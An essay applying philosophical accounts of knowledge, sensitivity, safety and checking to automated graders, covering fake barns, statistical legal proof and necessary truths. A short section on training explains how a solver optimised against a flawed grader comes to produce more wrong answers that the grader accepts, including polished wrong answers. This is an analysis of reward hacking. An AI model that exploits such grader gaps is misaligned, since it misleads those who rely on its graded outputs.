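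The filter is a program that multiplies 17 by 24, discards every response with a different answer and passes the rest to the accept-all grader. If the filter could not easily fail, the grader could not easily accept a wrong response, so its acceptance of 408 is safe. To test for sensitivity, we suppose that the response is wrong but still reaches the grader. This can happen only if the filter fails, and the grader would then accept the response. Its acceptance is therefore insensitive, however rarely the filter fails.

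The result changes if we count the filter as part of the method. The filter and the grader together would have stopped a wrong response, so their joint acceptance is sensitive. But the filter does all the checking. If someone used the accept-all grader elsewhere without the filter, it would accept wrong responses.

When the solver's most likely mistake gives 418, the grader's acceptance by casting out nines is sensitive, as before. But suppose the solver also copies answers out carelessly and could almost as easily have written 480. The grader would have accepted 480, so its acceptance of the correct answer is unsafe.

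In a similar case from Goldman, a faulty thermometer happens to show Mary's temperature correctly as 38 °C. In the closest case where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it, so her actual belief is sensitive. But in another close case, she reads the thermometer and forms a false belief.

Safety also avoids the odd result about closure that sensitivity gave for casting out nines. If the grader's acceptance of 408 is safe, then it doesn't accept a well-presented 480 in any nearby case, so its inference that the response is not a well-presented error is also safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts preserving closure as a strong point in favour of safety. However, the grader has done no extra checking, and the inferred claim is safe because this solver seldom swaps digits.

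### Fake barns and the grader's surroundings

Kripke's red barns are a variation on an older example of Goldman's, in which the real barn looks just like the fakes. A man happens to look at the only real barn in the area and believes he sees a barn. His eyesight is good, and in most places the same glance would have given him knowledge. Here he could easily have looked at a fake and believed the same thing, so his belief is unsafe. Many philosophers, though not all, deny that he knows.

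Whether a grader's verdict is safe likewise depends on its surroundings. Suppose the layout grader marks the work of careful pupils, whose rare mistakes come with crossings-out and unfinished lines. It could not easily accept a wrong answer from them, so when it accepts a tidy 408, its acceptance is safe. If it marks a class whose software typesets every answer neatly, right or wrong, it accepts the same 408 for the same reason, but the acceptance is unsafe because it could easily have accepted a wrong answer. Inspecting the grader or the response would not reveal this difference, and the grader's good record with the first class is no reason to trust it with the second.

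The barn case also shows why the verdict has to be about whatever response the solver hands in, rather than one particular response. If the man thinks "that is a barn" about the building in front of him, his belief is safe on Sosa's version, because that building could not easily have been anything else. Williamson and Pritchard can still call it unsafe, because he could easily have had a false belief about a different building. Similarly, a solution that gives 408 as the answer to 17 × 24 could not have been wrong, and the same problem arises for other necessary truths, but the solver could have handed in a different solution.

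Training can also change the surroundings. In one common kind of training, a solver produces many responses, a grader judges them, and an algorithm adjusts the solver to make the accepted kinds more likely. Suppose a solver gets hard multiplications right 10% of the time, swaps two digits of the right answer 2% of the time, and makes some other mistake 88% of the time. For simplicity, suppose also that the grader accepts the swapped digits and catches all other mistakes. If training makes all accepted answers more likely in the same proportion until the solver gives no others, the solver will be right 83% of the time and swap digits 17% of the time.

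The solver has improved a great deal, but wrong answers that the grader accepts have risen from one in 50 responses to one in six. The grader misses all the solver's remaining mistakes, so its correct acceptances are no longer sensitive either.

In this example, one acceptance in six was already false before training, and training can raise that proportion. If the grader gives scores and a polished wrong answer scores higher than a plain correct one, training favours the wrong one. A trick that the solver learns on questions it can't answer may also spread to questions it would otherwise have got right. So wrong answers that the grader would accept can be remote possibilities when someone tests the grader but become close ones once a solver has trained against it, even though the grader is unchanged.

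### One verdict or every verdict

The versions of safety also differ in how many beliefs they cover. Sosa's version covers only false beliefs in the same claim. Pritchard's later version covers any false belief that S could easily have formed in the same way. The Internet Encyclopedia gives an example that supports the wider condition. Pat draws cards from a hat and believes whatever is written on them. The first card reads "oranges are fruits", and the next reads "America is a province of Australia". Pat's belief about oranges could hardly have been false, but reading it on the card doesn't give her knowledge.

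The wider condition can also exclude too much. Zhao's *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety* discusses a case from Sven Bernecker in which a customer in a football bar correctly tells Mia that a match was a draw. The fans there are reliable about who won but often wrong about the exact score, and he could easily have given her a score instead. Mia seems to know that the match was a draw, though she could easily have got a false belief from the same source. A defender of the condition can describe her basis more narrowly, as testimony that the match was a draw, or deny that a claim about the score is close enough to count. Either way, whether the condition excludes her belief depends on how one describes the basis or measures the closeness of claims.

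Zhao also thinks that a belief can meet the wider condition and still be true by luck. In José Zalabardo's example, Roger has a friend, Novak, who is reliable about MI6 on every subject except one. Novak wrongly believes that MI6 keeps living brains in vats, and to hide this he tells Roger that it doesn't. Roger believes him and is right only because the mistake and the lie cancel out. Yet what Novak tells him about MI6 could not easily be false. A defender can reply that Roger could easily have formed another false belief, that Novak believes what he says. Zhao argues that a condition broad enough to count that belief will wrongly rule out knowledge in other cases.

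The narrower safety condition requires that the grader could not easily have accepted a wrong response, while the wider one requires that it could not easily have given any false verdict by the same method. Suppose the grader accepts "408" but would have rejected "four hundred and eight". That rejection would have been a false verdict, so the method is not safe in the wide sense. But the grader would not have been accepting a wrong response, so its acceptance of "408" can still be safe in the narrow sense, although it lacks adherence.

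Piller (2019) argues in *Beware of Safety* that safe beliefs are not worth wanting. He imagines that his brother notices an insult only when someone shouts obscenities in his face. Whenever the brother believes that someone has insulted him, he is right and could not easily have been wrong, but he misses every subtle insult. A grader that accepts only exact copies of a model answer has the same weakness. According to Piller, we want to be safe from error, which means getting the answer right whatever it turns out to be, and a safe belief doesn't guarantee that.

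Piller's main argument is about what it is to want the truth. He imagines looking at his watch on the morning of his wedding and believing that it is ten to nine, which means that he will be late. He badly wants to know the time, but he doesn't want this belief to be true, in the actual case or in nearby ones. He wants to believe that it is ten to nine if it is, and not to believe it if it isn't. He compares this to buying shoes, where we look for shoes that fit our feet rather than feet that fit the shoes. He thinks that testing for safety gets this backwards, because it starts from the belief and checks whether the world fits it.

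Sosa had already partly answered this by arguing that we can want to believe something only if it is true, even if we don't want it to be true. For example, a patient who doesn't want to be ill may still want her test to come back positive only if she is ill.

People who use graders often have this kind of interest. A company that publishes every accepted answer and discards the rest will be harmed by false acceptances but may hardly notice false rejections. Piller allows that the two kinds of mistake can do different amounts of harm. His point still counts against inferring too much from safe acceptances, since the accept-all grader behind its filter accepts safely even though it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

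### Knowledge without safety

Other critics argue that an unsafe belief can still be knowledge. Juan Comesaña gave an example in 2005, which Bogardus (2012) quotes and rejects in *Knowledge Under Threat*. Andy is holding a Halloween party at a house that is hard to find, so Judy stands at a crossroads and sends guests down the left road. Andy doesn't want Michael to come, so if Judy sees Michael, she is to give him the same directions and then phone Andy, who will move the party to a house down the right road. Comesaña very nearly goes disguised as Michael but decides against it, and Judy sends him down the left road. Comesaña seems to know where the party is, yet he could easily have believed the same thing on the same basis and been wrong.

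Bogardus replies that the danger had passed by the time Comesaña formed his belief. Someone who finds his gas mask just before poison gas fills the room was in danger a moment earlier but is safe when he breathes in. Likewise, once Comesaña reaches the crossroads looking nothing like Michael, Judy's directions won't mislead him.

This reply is hard to carry over to graders. The solver finishes a response before the grader judges it, so if we hold the whole past fixed, the response ends in 408 in every case we consider, and even the accept-all grader's acceptance is safe. The Internet Encyclopedia makes the same point about memory. If all nearby cases had to share the actual past, my belief that I went to the gym yesterday would be safe just because it was true. So we have to let some of the past vary, and we need a reason to vary the solver's slip but not Comesaña's choice of costume.

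In Bogardus's own counterexample, the danger is present when the belief is formed. The world's most accurate clock hangs in Smith's office. Someone has left a radioactive isotope near it, and when the isotope decays, which could happen at any moment, the clock will freeze at 8:22. Smith always arrives between 8:20 and 8:25. Today she arrives at 8:22, while the clock is still working perfectly, and reads the time from it. Bogardus finds it obvious that she knows the time. But she could easily have come in a minute later and read 8:22 off a frozen clock, so her belief is unsafe.

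The recomputing grader would be in a similar position if it ran on a machine with a fault that could at any moment make it accept every answer. Suppose the fault hasn't taken effect yet, and the grader multiplies 17 by 24 and accepts 408. It has checked the answer properly, but it could easily have been accepting wrong answers by now.

Defenders of safety can reply that Smith's method is reading a working clock. In the cases where the clock has frozen, she is unknowingly using a different method, so those cases don't count. Williamson describes methods this way, treating drinking pure water and drinking water with an undetectable toxin in it as different bases for believing that the water is pure. The same reply works for the Halloween party if Comesaña's method is to rely on a sincere informant. It also fits how we treat instruments, since we don't call a compass unreliable because it would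 fail beside a strong magnet.

The reply needs a limit, because if the method could include looking at a real barn, every true belief about barns would be safe. Defenders have to keep the fact in question out of the method, and Baumann (2008), in *Is Knowledge Safe?*, doubts that they can. In his example, two bank robbers, Gottit and Nogood, each wear a perfect mask of the other. Gottit's mask slips, for the only time in his career, and a passer-by called Frank sees who he is. Frank knows that the robber is Gottit, but he could easily have seen Nogood in his Gottit mask and believed the same thing. To treat seeing Gottit's real face and seeing the Gottit mask as different methods, defenders need a relevant difference between them, and the only one Baumann can find is that Frank's belief is true in the first case and false in the second.

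The line is easier to draw for a grader. We can hold fixed that its machine works and that it has the right answer key, and let the response vary. The acceptance of 408 on the faulty machine is then safe. But whoever runs the machine will want to know about the fault, so a description that includes the machine's possible failures is more useful for them.

### Which cases are nearby

All these arguments depend on which cases count as nearby, and critics say philosophers decide this by first deciding who knows. Suppose the nearest fake barn had been too far away for the man to reach. Someone who thinks he would then know will say the fakes are no longer nearby, and someone who thinks he still wouldn't know will say they are still nearby.

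Williamson accepts this. He says that anyone who tried to apply safety without relying on a grasp of knowledge would very likely get the wrong answer. He offers the condition as a guide to how knowledge is structured, not as a test. Bogardus points out that this makes counterexamples impossible. If we judge that Smith knows, we have thereby judged that no case of error is similar enough to stop her from knowing. For the same reason, the condition can't help anyone find out whether a grader's verdict amounts to knowledge.

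For the other versions, Bogardus recommends starting with ordinary statements about what would happen rather than impressions of similarity. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war" seems true, although a world after a nuclear war is very unlike ours. So for a grader, we should ask whether it would be right if it were to accept an answer it is given.

Baumann doubts that cases can be ranked by closeness in a non-arbitrary way. He argues that two people can disagree about whether a case is close without either being mistaken, but they can't both be right if they disagree about whether Frank knows that the robber is Gottit. If knowledge required safety, we would not expect it to be clear that Frank knows but unclear whether his belief is safe.

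This is less of a problem for people who use graders, because they can list the solvers, questions and kinds of mistake they care about. Whether the grader would accept a wrong answer in any of those cases is then a factual question, which they can answer without deciding who knows what. But two users with different lists may reach different conclusions about the same acceptance, and the safety condition doesn't specify which list to use when deciding whether the grader knows.

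## Checking an answer and betting on base rates

Ernie, who drops his rubbish down a reliable chute, seems to know that it is in the basement, but he hasn't checked, because he hasn't gone down to look. Wes Siscoe draws this contrast in *Checking and the Argument from Inquiry*, which discusses Guido Melchior's argument in *Knowing and Checking* (2019) that sensitivity is necessary for checking whether something is true but not for knowing it. If Melchior is right, sensitivity matters for graders even if it isn't part of the definition of knowledge, because people use graders to check.

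### What it takes to check

On Melchior's account, S has checked that p is true by method M if and only if:

1. S intentionally used M to determine whether p is true.
2. M is a suitable method for checking p, which above all means that it is sensitive.
3. M correctly indicated that p is true.

Nozick's condition is about what S would have believed, whereas this one is about what the method would have indicated. We can therefore ask whether a grader is fit for checking before it has given any verdicts, and without deciding whether it has beliefs. The intention to check can come from the grader's user, just as it comes from a nurse who checks a patient's temperature with a thermometer.

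Melchior (2022), in *Précis on Knowing and Checking*, rules out three kinds of method as ways of checking. Random methods give their answers by chance, opposing methods always give the wrong answer, and monotonous methods give the same answer whether p is true or false. A grader that tosses a coin is random, one that recomputes the product but has "accept" and "reject" swapped is opposing, and the accept-all grader is monotonous. Melchior says all three would indicate that p is true if it were false. This is too strong for the coin, which would reject a wrong response half the time, though a coin toss still isn't a check.

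Safety isn't enough for checking. In an example of Melchior's, a doctor wants to find out whether a patient has exotitis, an invented disease so rare that the patient could not easily have had it. The doctor consults only the statistics and concludes that the patient doesn't have it. This conclusion is true and safe, but the doctor would have reached it even if the patient had been ill. Melchior says that the doctor has checked how likely the disease is, not whether the patient has it.

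The accept-all grader behind a filter is in the same position. Its acceptance of 408 is safe, so a philosopher who requires only safety might count it as knowledge, but the grader hasn't checked anything. A user who already has the filter would want a grader for the rare occasion when the filter fails, and this grader wouldn't help then.

Separating checking from knowing also makes the failure of closure easier to accept. Someone who has cast out nines can sensibly say "I've checked the answer, though not for swapped digits", while the corresponding claim about knowledge sounds absurd. The red barn case is still awkward, because Melchior has to say that the traveller checked that there was a red barn without checking that there was a barn. He accepts this to keep his account unified.

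He also thinks that checking affects our judgements about knowledge. When we ask whether something is true and consider how to find out, we tend to deny that anyone knows it by an insensitive method, but we are more lenient at other times. Anyone evaluating a grader is already asking whether its verdicts are right, so the impression that an insensitive grader doesn't know may come from noticing that it hasn't checked. This is a psychological claim, and Melchior (2023), in *Replies to the Critics of Knowing and Checking*, agrees that it needs testing.

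### Objections from the 2022 symposium

In *Checking out Checking* (2022), Baumann questions whether checking has to be sensitive. In his example, a substance catches fire under certain conditions, and a chemist looks at a chart that lists only phosphorus as doing this. The chemist says it's phosphorus and that he has checked. Baumann thinks this is a normal use of "checked", although the chart rests on induction and would still have pointed to phosphorus if the substance had been something else.

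Melchior replies that if nothing but phosphorus can ignite under those conditions, consulting the chart is a sensitive method. If the chart recorded only what usually happens, we would no longer say that the chemist had checked. He grants that, looking back, we may say someone checked if she meant to find out and got the right result by a reasonable method. But before the result is in, it seems odd to say that she can check by a method that would give the same result either way. People usually choose a grader before its results are in. Once the accept-all grader has accepted a hundred correct answers, it is easy to think it was checking them.

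Baumann also argues that checking a claim always means checking it against a particular alternative. Someone who checks that Peter cleaned the kitchen might be checking that it was Peter rather than Frank, or that it was the kitchen rather than another room. Melchior accepts that some checks work this way and gives them their own condition. To check p rather than q, we need a method that would not indicate p if q were true instead. But he denies that every check is like this. Someone who looks for milk in the fridge wants to know whether there is any, and isn't comparing milk with yoghurt.

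Even if he is right about the milk, naming the alternative is useful for graders. Casting out nines checks that the answer is 408 rather than 418, but not that it is 408 rather than 480. If no alternative is named, whether it checks that the answer is correct depends on which mistake the solver could most easily have made, which users seldom know. They can more easily find out which wrong answers the grader catches.

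Melchior believes his account avoids the problem of how to describe the method, because the method is whatever the person intends to use. Baumann objects that people often can't describe their methods completely. Melchior regards this as only a practical difficulty, but it is a serious one with graders. A teacher may intend to use a certain model with a careful prompt and not know that the model accepts any short response with a clear final line.

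Becker argues that sensitivity is relevant to knowledge, though not strictly required for it. He says that in many cases we don't know something if we would have believed it even if it were false, and that this is a feature of knowledge that safety doesn't capture. He prefers the plain conditional, without any clause about methods. Melchior has some sympathy for leaving methods out in the case of knowledge, but says that checking is an action and always uses some method.

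The filter example supports Melchior. The accept-all grader checked nothing, but its verdict still meets the plain conditional because the filter would have discarded a wrong response.

Danilo Šuster proposes a more modest standard, under which a check has to deal with serious possibilities of error but not remote ones. He defends a doctor who calculates from observations as well as statistics and concludes that a patient doesn't have exotitis. Šuster thinks that if the patient's family complained, the dispute would be about whether the doctor had checked well enough. Melchior thinks it would be about what the doctor had checked, which was again only how likely the disease was. Melchior adds that when someone asks whether a patient has exotitis, the disease is a serious possibility, however rare it is.

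Both agree that sensitivity restricted in Šuster's way is equivalent to safety. By that standard, the accept-all grader behind its filter would be checking, which seems wrong. But Šuster is right that some checks are better than others, and Melchior allows this as long as the method wouldn't accept a wrong answer anyway. A grader that catches most kinds of error is still checking, though less well than the recomputing grader.

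Siscoe asks why we are reluctant to say that someone knows something she is still checking. Checking is a form of inquiry, and some philosophers hold that we shouldn't inquire into what we already know. That would explain why it sounds odd to say "I know that it is raining, but I'm going to check whether it is raining." But it isn't odd to know that you locked the car and double-check to be certain. Siscoe therefore suggests the weaker explanation that most inquiries stop once we know the answer, so we are surprised when one continues.

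Melchior doubts that a rule against inquiring into what we know can explain the reluctance, because inquiring into something doesn't explain why we fail to know it, even if knowing it may explain why we needn't inquire. He also thinks checking can't use insensitive methods such as statistics, though other kinds of inquiry can.

*Why Double-Check?* (2022) argues that people can have good reason to check what they already know. A teacher might know from a solver's long record that its answer is right and still want a grader to check it. A grader that relies on the same record would add nothing. A second layout grader wouldn't help check the first either, because it would accept the same wrong answers. Melchior makes this point about sources of information in general.

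### Ninety correct answers in a hundred

Suppose that 90 of 100 responses are correct. The accept-all grader is right 90% of the time but accepts all ten wrong responses. A base-rate grader would reach the same verdicts for a better reason. It doesn't read the responses, but it knows what share is correct, accepting them all if that share is above half and rejecting them all if it is below.

Whether the 90 correct acceptances are safe depends on the solver. If it occasionally slips on any kind of question, it could easily have got any of the 90 wrong, and the acceptances are unsafe. If all ten errors are on one hard topic and it almost never slips elsewhere, acceptances on the other topics may be safe. In both cases all 90 are insensitive, because the grader would still have accepted a wrong response.

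Another grader rejects any response whose working skips a step. Suppose six of the ten wrong responses and nine of the 90 correct ones skip a step. The table compares the four graders on these responses and on a harder set in which only 40 of 100 are correct. It assumes that in the harder set, too, 60% of wrong responses and 10% of correct ones skip a step.

| Grader | Right verdicts, 90 correct | Wrong responses rejected | Right verdicts, 40 correct | Wrong responses rejected |
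| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept-all | 90 | 0 of 10 | 40 | 0 of 60 |
| Base-rate | 90 | 0 of 10 | 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Skipped-step | 87 | 6 of 10 | 72 | 36 of 60 |
| Recomputing | 100 | 10 of 10 | 100 | 60 of 60 |

On the harder set, the base-rate grader rejects every response, including the 40 correct ones. Its verdicts depend only on which set a response belongs to.

On the easier set, the skipped-step grader is right less often than the two that read nothing, although it is the only one of the three that catches any errors. Nine of the 15 responses it rejects are correct. A grader that detected skipped steps but was designed only to maximize accuracy would therefore accept every response. It would have evidence about each response, since a skipped step would raise its estimate that the response was wrong from 10% to 40%, but its verdict would stay the same. The same can happen to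 Šuster's doctor if the disease is so rare that no observation would change the conclusion.

If the grader reported its estimates instead, its user could decide what to do with them. In another of Melchior's examples, one pizza in a hundred contains soy oil, and a diner's pizza happens to have none. She seems to know this from the figures if little depends on it. If she is allergic, she doesn't seem to know it unless she has asked the chef. Becker says she should have checked.

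How much checking a grader's user needs to do depends on how bad a false acceptance is compared with a false rejection. A response with a skipped step has a 40% chance of being wrong, so it is worth rejecting if a false acceptance is more than one and a half times as bad as a false rejection. Without any evidence about individual responses, each has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the user should skip checking and accept them all, or reject them all if a false acceptance is more than nine times as bad.

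### Statistical evidence in court

Courts face the same choice. In an example that goes back to L. Jonathan Cohen, the organisers of a football match sue a man for getting in without paying. A photograph shows him in the stadium, but nobody issued tickets or receipts. Of the 1,000 people in the seats, only 200 had paid, so it is 80% likely that he didn't pay. In a second version, there are no such figures, but a police officer testifies that she saw him climb the fence, which also makes it 80% likely that he didn't pay.

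In American and British civil trials, a claim is supposed to succeed if it is more likely true than not. Both versions meet that standard, yet most scholars and practitioners would find against the man on the officer's evidence but not on the figures. A court that relied on the figures would have to find against everyone in the stadium. It would be right 80% of the time, but it would wrongly find against all 200 people who had paid.

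In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher used sensitivity to explain the difference. If the man had paid, the officer would probably not have testified that she saw him climb the fence, but the attendance figures would have been practically the same. They think courts should care about incentives, not knowledge for its own sake. If a court would find against people whether or not they had paid, the threat of being sued gives nobody a reason to pay.

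This argument also applies to training. If a grader accepts right and wrong responses alike, a solver trained on its verdicts gets no more reward for being right, so the training doesn't push it towards correct answers. The argument doesn't apply to a grader whose verdicts have no effect on the solver. Someone using such a grader has a different reason to want sensitivity: finding the wrong answers.

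Michael Blome-Tillmann objected that statistical evidence can be sensitive but inadequate. In his example, Sarah usually watches the match in a pub because she can't afford a ticket. One day she sees people climbing into the stadium and joins them. Cameras show her inside, where 80% of the spectators haven't paid. If she hadn't climbed in, she would have been in the pub and nobody would have sued her, so the court's verdict is sensitive. But the case against her seems no better than the case against the man.

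In *The sensitivity of legal proof*, Melchior (2024) replies by dividing the proof into steps. The first step uses the cameras to establish that Sarah was in the stadium, and it is sensitive. The second uses the figures to establish that, given that she was there, she hadn't paid. This step is insensitive because the figures would have been the same if she had paid. Melchior requires either that every relevant step be sensitive or that the proof as a whole rule out each relevant alternative, such as the possibility that she was there and had paid.

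The same requirement is useful for graders. Suppose a grader checks that a response has a final answer, then accepts it because 90% of responses with a final answer are correct. If a solver that got stuck would have left the answer blank, the acceptance is sensitive overall, but the second step is only a bet on the base rate. In court, the two sides help to decide which steps matter. Sarah's lawyer would concede that she was in the stadium and deny that she got in without paying. With a grader, the user usually has to decide which steps matter.

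Michael Pardo argued in "Safety vs. Sensitivity" (2018) that safety matters more than sensitivity in court. Like Sarah Moss, he used an example in which the evidence is insensitive but seems good enough. In Moss's version, a video shows a company's employees tipping a bag of rubbish into a chute that empties into the Grand Canyon. As with Ernie's rubbish, the video would have been the same if the bag had snagged. Melchior replies that a court would also need evidence of pollution in the canyon. Given the pollution, if somebody else had caused it, there would probably have been no such video, so the evidence is sensitive at each step.

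In an earlier example from Pardo (2010), a woman is hit by what looks like the only taxi in town. The jury finds against its owner because a video shows a car just like his. It was his car, but the jury doesn't know that the town has hundreds of identical cars. Pardo says the verdict is defective because it is unsafe. McBride (2017), in *Safety*, remarks that the verdict is probably insensitive as well, so the example doesn't show which condition matters.

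Melchior argues against relying on safety with the example of a witness so prejudiced that she would accuse the defendant whether or not he was guilty. If his innocence is a remote possibility, a verdict based on her evidence is safe, but he hasn't had a fair chance. Similarly, if a grader always accepts a favoured solver's work, its acceptances may be safe when the solver is good enough, even though the grader doesn't check the work.

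McBride argues that a jury can know that a defendant is guilty even if its verdict is unsafe. His example resembles Comesaña's Halloween party. Baggio, a guilty mafioso, is on trial, and an honest witness is ready to testify against him. A rival gang wants a conviction and fears that Baggio's brother will get onto the jury and block it. If the brother gets on, the gang will secretly replace Baggio with an innocent double and tell only the brother. The brother passes 99 of the 100 tests for joining the jury, but is found out by chance at the last one. The trial goes ahead normally and the jury convicts Baggio. The jury seems to know that he is guilty, though it could easily have convicted the double on the same evidence.

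Pardo holds that legal proof aims at knowledge, and that knowledge must be safe. McBride says Pardo must deny that this jury knows, deny that its verdict is unsafe, or give up his view of the aim of legal proof. The first two options are also open to someone who thinks a grader's verdicts must be safe to count as knowledge, because the example doesn't depend on the purpose of a trial. The third concerns the aim of courts. Someone who uses a grader can want safe verdicts because of the errors they rule out, whether or not knowledge requires safety.

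In *Knowledge and Legal Proof Between Modality and Explanation*, Mortini (2022) defends a version of safety as a condition on knowledge but rejects both safety and sensitivity as accounts of legal proof. He thinks proof in court is an inference to the best explanation, in which one explanation has to do better than its rivals. This fits the stadium example, because the man climbing the fence would explain the officer's testimony but not why only 200 people had paid.

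Explanation and sensitivity often give the same result for graders too. The answer's correctness explains why it matches the recomputed product, but not why 90% of the other answers are correct. Mortini's division also gives a reason not to assume that the right standard for a grader must be a condition on knowledge. Melchior's account of checking avoids that assumption by starting from the grader's purpose.

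Some arguments against statistical verdicts depend on what courts are for. Courts punish people, and by tradition they treat convicting the innocent as much worse than acquitting the guilty, so they have a special reason to insist that the evidence would not have pointed to guilt if the defendant were innocent. A grader's user may have the opposite priority, for example if people will review every accepted answer but none of the rejected ones. Fairness to the individual matters a great deal when a school fails a pupil's correct work because most of her class got the question wrong, but little when a grader rejects one of a language model's many attempts at a problem.

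## Answers that could not have been false

The product of 17 and 24 is 408 in every possible world, which makes this claim a necessary truth. Sensitivity concerns what would have happened if a claim had been false, but there is no possible case in which a necessary truth is false. On the standard semantics, a conditional with an impossible "if" part is true whatever follows, so every belief in a necessary truth is, in Blome-Tillmann's phrase, "sensitive by default". Safety doesn't rule out any of these beliefs either, because a necessary truth is true in all the nearby cases where someone believes it.

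Suppose someone asks a coin-tossing grader whether 17 × 24 = 408, and it answers yes because the coin lands heads. This lucky guess meets both the sensitivity and safety conditions.

Many of the answers that graders assess could not have been false. If the last line of a proof follows from the axioms, it could not have failed to follow. Whether a program sorts every list correctly depends only on its text and the rules of the programming language, so a program that does could not have failed to, although the machine running it could have crashed.

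Adherence can still fail, since the coin could have landed tails. Nozick therefore required only adherence for necessary truths. Melchior (2020), in *Sensitivity, safety, and impossible worlds*, objects with the example of Damien, whose cult teaches that any two three-digit numbers add up to 666. Damien is bad at arithmetic and believes on the cult's authority that 352 + 314 = 666. His belief is true, and it is adherent because he would have held it in any nearby case, but it isn't knowledge. The accept-all grader's verdicts on theorems are also true and adherent, so if adherence were enough, they would all count as knowledge.

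Pritchard at first left necessary truths out of his account. Hirvelä, in *Global Safety*, replies that the same difficulty arises for other truths, and uses an example from John Greco. Fred is colour-blind and believes that the frog in front of him is green. Evolution has made all the local frogs green, and no others could easily have got there, so his belief is safe. But he doesn't know what colour the frog is. The claim could have been false, though not easily. The accept-all grader behind its filter was another such case.

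### Making the verdict about the response

The simplest repair is to treat the verdict as a claim about whatever response the solver submits. The solver could have submitted 418, and the coin-tossing grader might well have accepted it, so the grader's acceptance of 408 is neither sensitive nor safe.

A teacher who reads the verdict may come to believe that 17 × 24 = 408, which is again a necessary truth. But she infers it from the claims that the response says 408 and that the response is correct, both of which could have been false. We can test her belief by testing those claims.

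A grader that compares every response with one number poses a harder problem. Suppose its maker typed in 408 because that is her house number, and would have done so for any question. When the grader marks responses to 17 × 24, it accepts 408 and rejects everything else. It would have rejected any wrong response, so its acceptance of 408 is both sensitive and safe. Yet it has the right number by luck. The repair deals with luck in the response but not in the answer key, and the claim that the key is right is also a necessary truth.

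### Counting other false beliefs

Another repair is Pritchard's later version of safety, under which a belief is unsafe if the same method could easily have produced a false belief, even one about a different claim. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that 42 × 17 = 714 or that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40. The toss leads her to believe the first claim, which is true. She could just as easily have believed the second, which is false, so her belief is unsafe even though 42 × 17 could not have been anything but 714.

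This repair also rules out the coin-tossing grader, which could easily have accepted 418. Whether it rules out the house-number grader depends on which questions could easily have come up. If the test could easily have included 17 × 25, the grader could easily have wrongly accepted 408 as the answer. If the grader only ever marks 17 × 24, it never gives a false verdict, so the repair does not rule it out.

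Critics of Pritchard have given examples of the second sort. Melchior imagines René, who in 1950 belongs to a cult that believes whatever is written in a historical document. The document lists, without proofs, the theorems Fermat proved and his last theorem, which nobody had yet proved. Everything on the list is a necessary truth, so René could not easily have got a false belief from it, but he still doesn't know that the last theorem is true. *Towards an Account of Epistemic Luck for Necessary Truths* (Collin 2018) has a similar case in which Gullible Joe believes whatever a toy 8-ball displays, and the 8-ball happens to display only necessary truths.

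The repair can also be too strict. Someone in fake-barn country who looks at a rock and believes it is a rock seems to know this, even though he could easily have used the same eyesight and mistaken a fake barn for a real one. So we need to limit which false beliefs count against knowledge. Williamson counts only beliefs in claims "close" to the one believed, but Hirvelä finds it very hard to say what closeness could mean for necessary truths. Suppose two claims are close when one is true in a world much like one where the other is true. Then 12 × 13 = 146 isn't close to 12 × 13 = 156, because the first equation isn't true in any world.

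Hirvelä's own condition, global safety, counts only false answers to the question the person is trying to settle. In his example, Paige asks a broken calculator for 12 × 13, and it shows 156, but it gives answers at random. She could easily have got a false answer to her question, so her belief is unsafe. The man looking at the rock wants to know what that object is, and he could not easily have been wrong about that.

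The condition also requires the person to be using a competence, meaning a stable disposition to reach true beliefs and avoid false ones about some range of subjects in suitable conditions. Paige's competence is her general ability to use calculators, which she would also be using if this one showed a wrong answer. If the question is whether responses to 17 × 24 are correct, the house-number grader could not easily give a false answer, so its answer is safe, and it fails the condition only because it has no competence at multiplication. The same might be said of René and his document.

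### Worlds where 17 × 24 is not 408

Melchior prefers to take the impossible case seriously. He draws on Daniel Nolan, who proposed in 1997 using impossible worlds as well as possible ones to judge what would have happened. One of Nolan's examples is squaring the circle, which Thomas Hobbes attempted and mathematicians have shown to be impossible. It seems true that if Hobbes had succeeded, sick children in the South American mountains would not have cared, and false that they would have. The standard semantics makes both claims true. On Nolan's view, an impossible world where Hobbes succeeds and the children don't care is closer to ours than one where he succeeds and they do.

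Melchior applies this to three calculators that each show 182 for 13 × 14. One works properly, one shows random numbers, and one is stuck on 182. He says that if the product had not been 182, the working calculator would have shown something else, the random one might still have shown 182, and the stuck one certainly would have. So only a belief based on the working calculator is sensitive.

The recomputing grader is like the working calculator, and the house-number grader is like the stuck one, because the grader's maker would still have lived at number 408 if 17 × 24 had been something else. So the house-number grader counts as faulty under this repair even if no other question could ever come up. The repair also distinguishes it from a grader whose maker worked out the key by multiplying, since she would presumably have typed in a different number if the product had been different.

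But it is unclear why the working calculator would have shown something else. It is a circuit, and if we keep the circuit as it is, it should go on showing 182. Melchior holds fixed that the working calculator is reliable, but for the stuck one he holds fixed how it is built. He compares the working calculator to a reliable search engine for phone numbers, which would show a different number for someone if hers were different. But a chain of events connects her number to the search engine, and nothing like that connects the product of 13 and 14 to a circuit. A defender can say that "a device that multiplies" is the natural description of a working calculator. That may be right, but anyone who describes it that way is already assuming that it is a good way to find the product.

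Nolan tentatively suggested that every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one. If so, impossible worlds never count as nearby when a possible world is available, and beliefs formed with any of the three calculators still count as safe. To avoid this result, a defender of safety needs the further assumption that some impossible worlds are very close, closer than the brain-in-a-vat worlds that defenders such as Sosa and Pritchard treat as too remote to matter. Melchior concludes that sensitivity handles necessary truths better than safety does. Blome-Tillmann had concluded the opposite, but he set impossible worlds aside.

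Some philosophers reject this approach. Williamson thinks that all conditionals with impossible "if" parts are true, and that we misjudge them because we rely on a rule of thumb that two conditionals with the same "if" part and opposite conclusions can't both be true. Melchior replies that other philosophers have convincingly answered this explanation, and that ordinary judgement supports his own view until someone explains it away.

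Šuster, in *A Note on Knowing and Checking* (2022), prefers not to use impossible worlds. On his view, a method is bad for checking a necessary truth if it could easily have led to a different belief that was false. The coin-tossing grader fails because it could easily have said that 408 was wrong. Šuster is extending to checking an idea that Pritchard and Hirvelä apply to knowledge, so René is a problem for his view too.

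Šuster responds that Fermat was a brilliant mathematician who would not have written down his last theorem if it had been false, so René's document may be a sensitive source even by Melchior's standard. Melchior answers that Fermat probably lacked the tools to prove the theorem and could have believed it anyway. This dispute doesn't arise for the house-number grader, since nobody thinks its maker's address depends on arithmetic.

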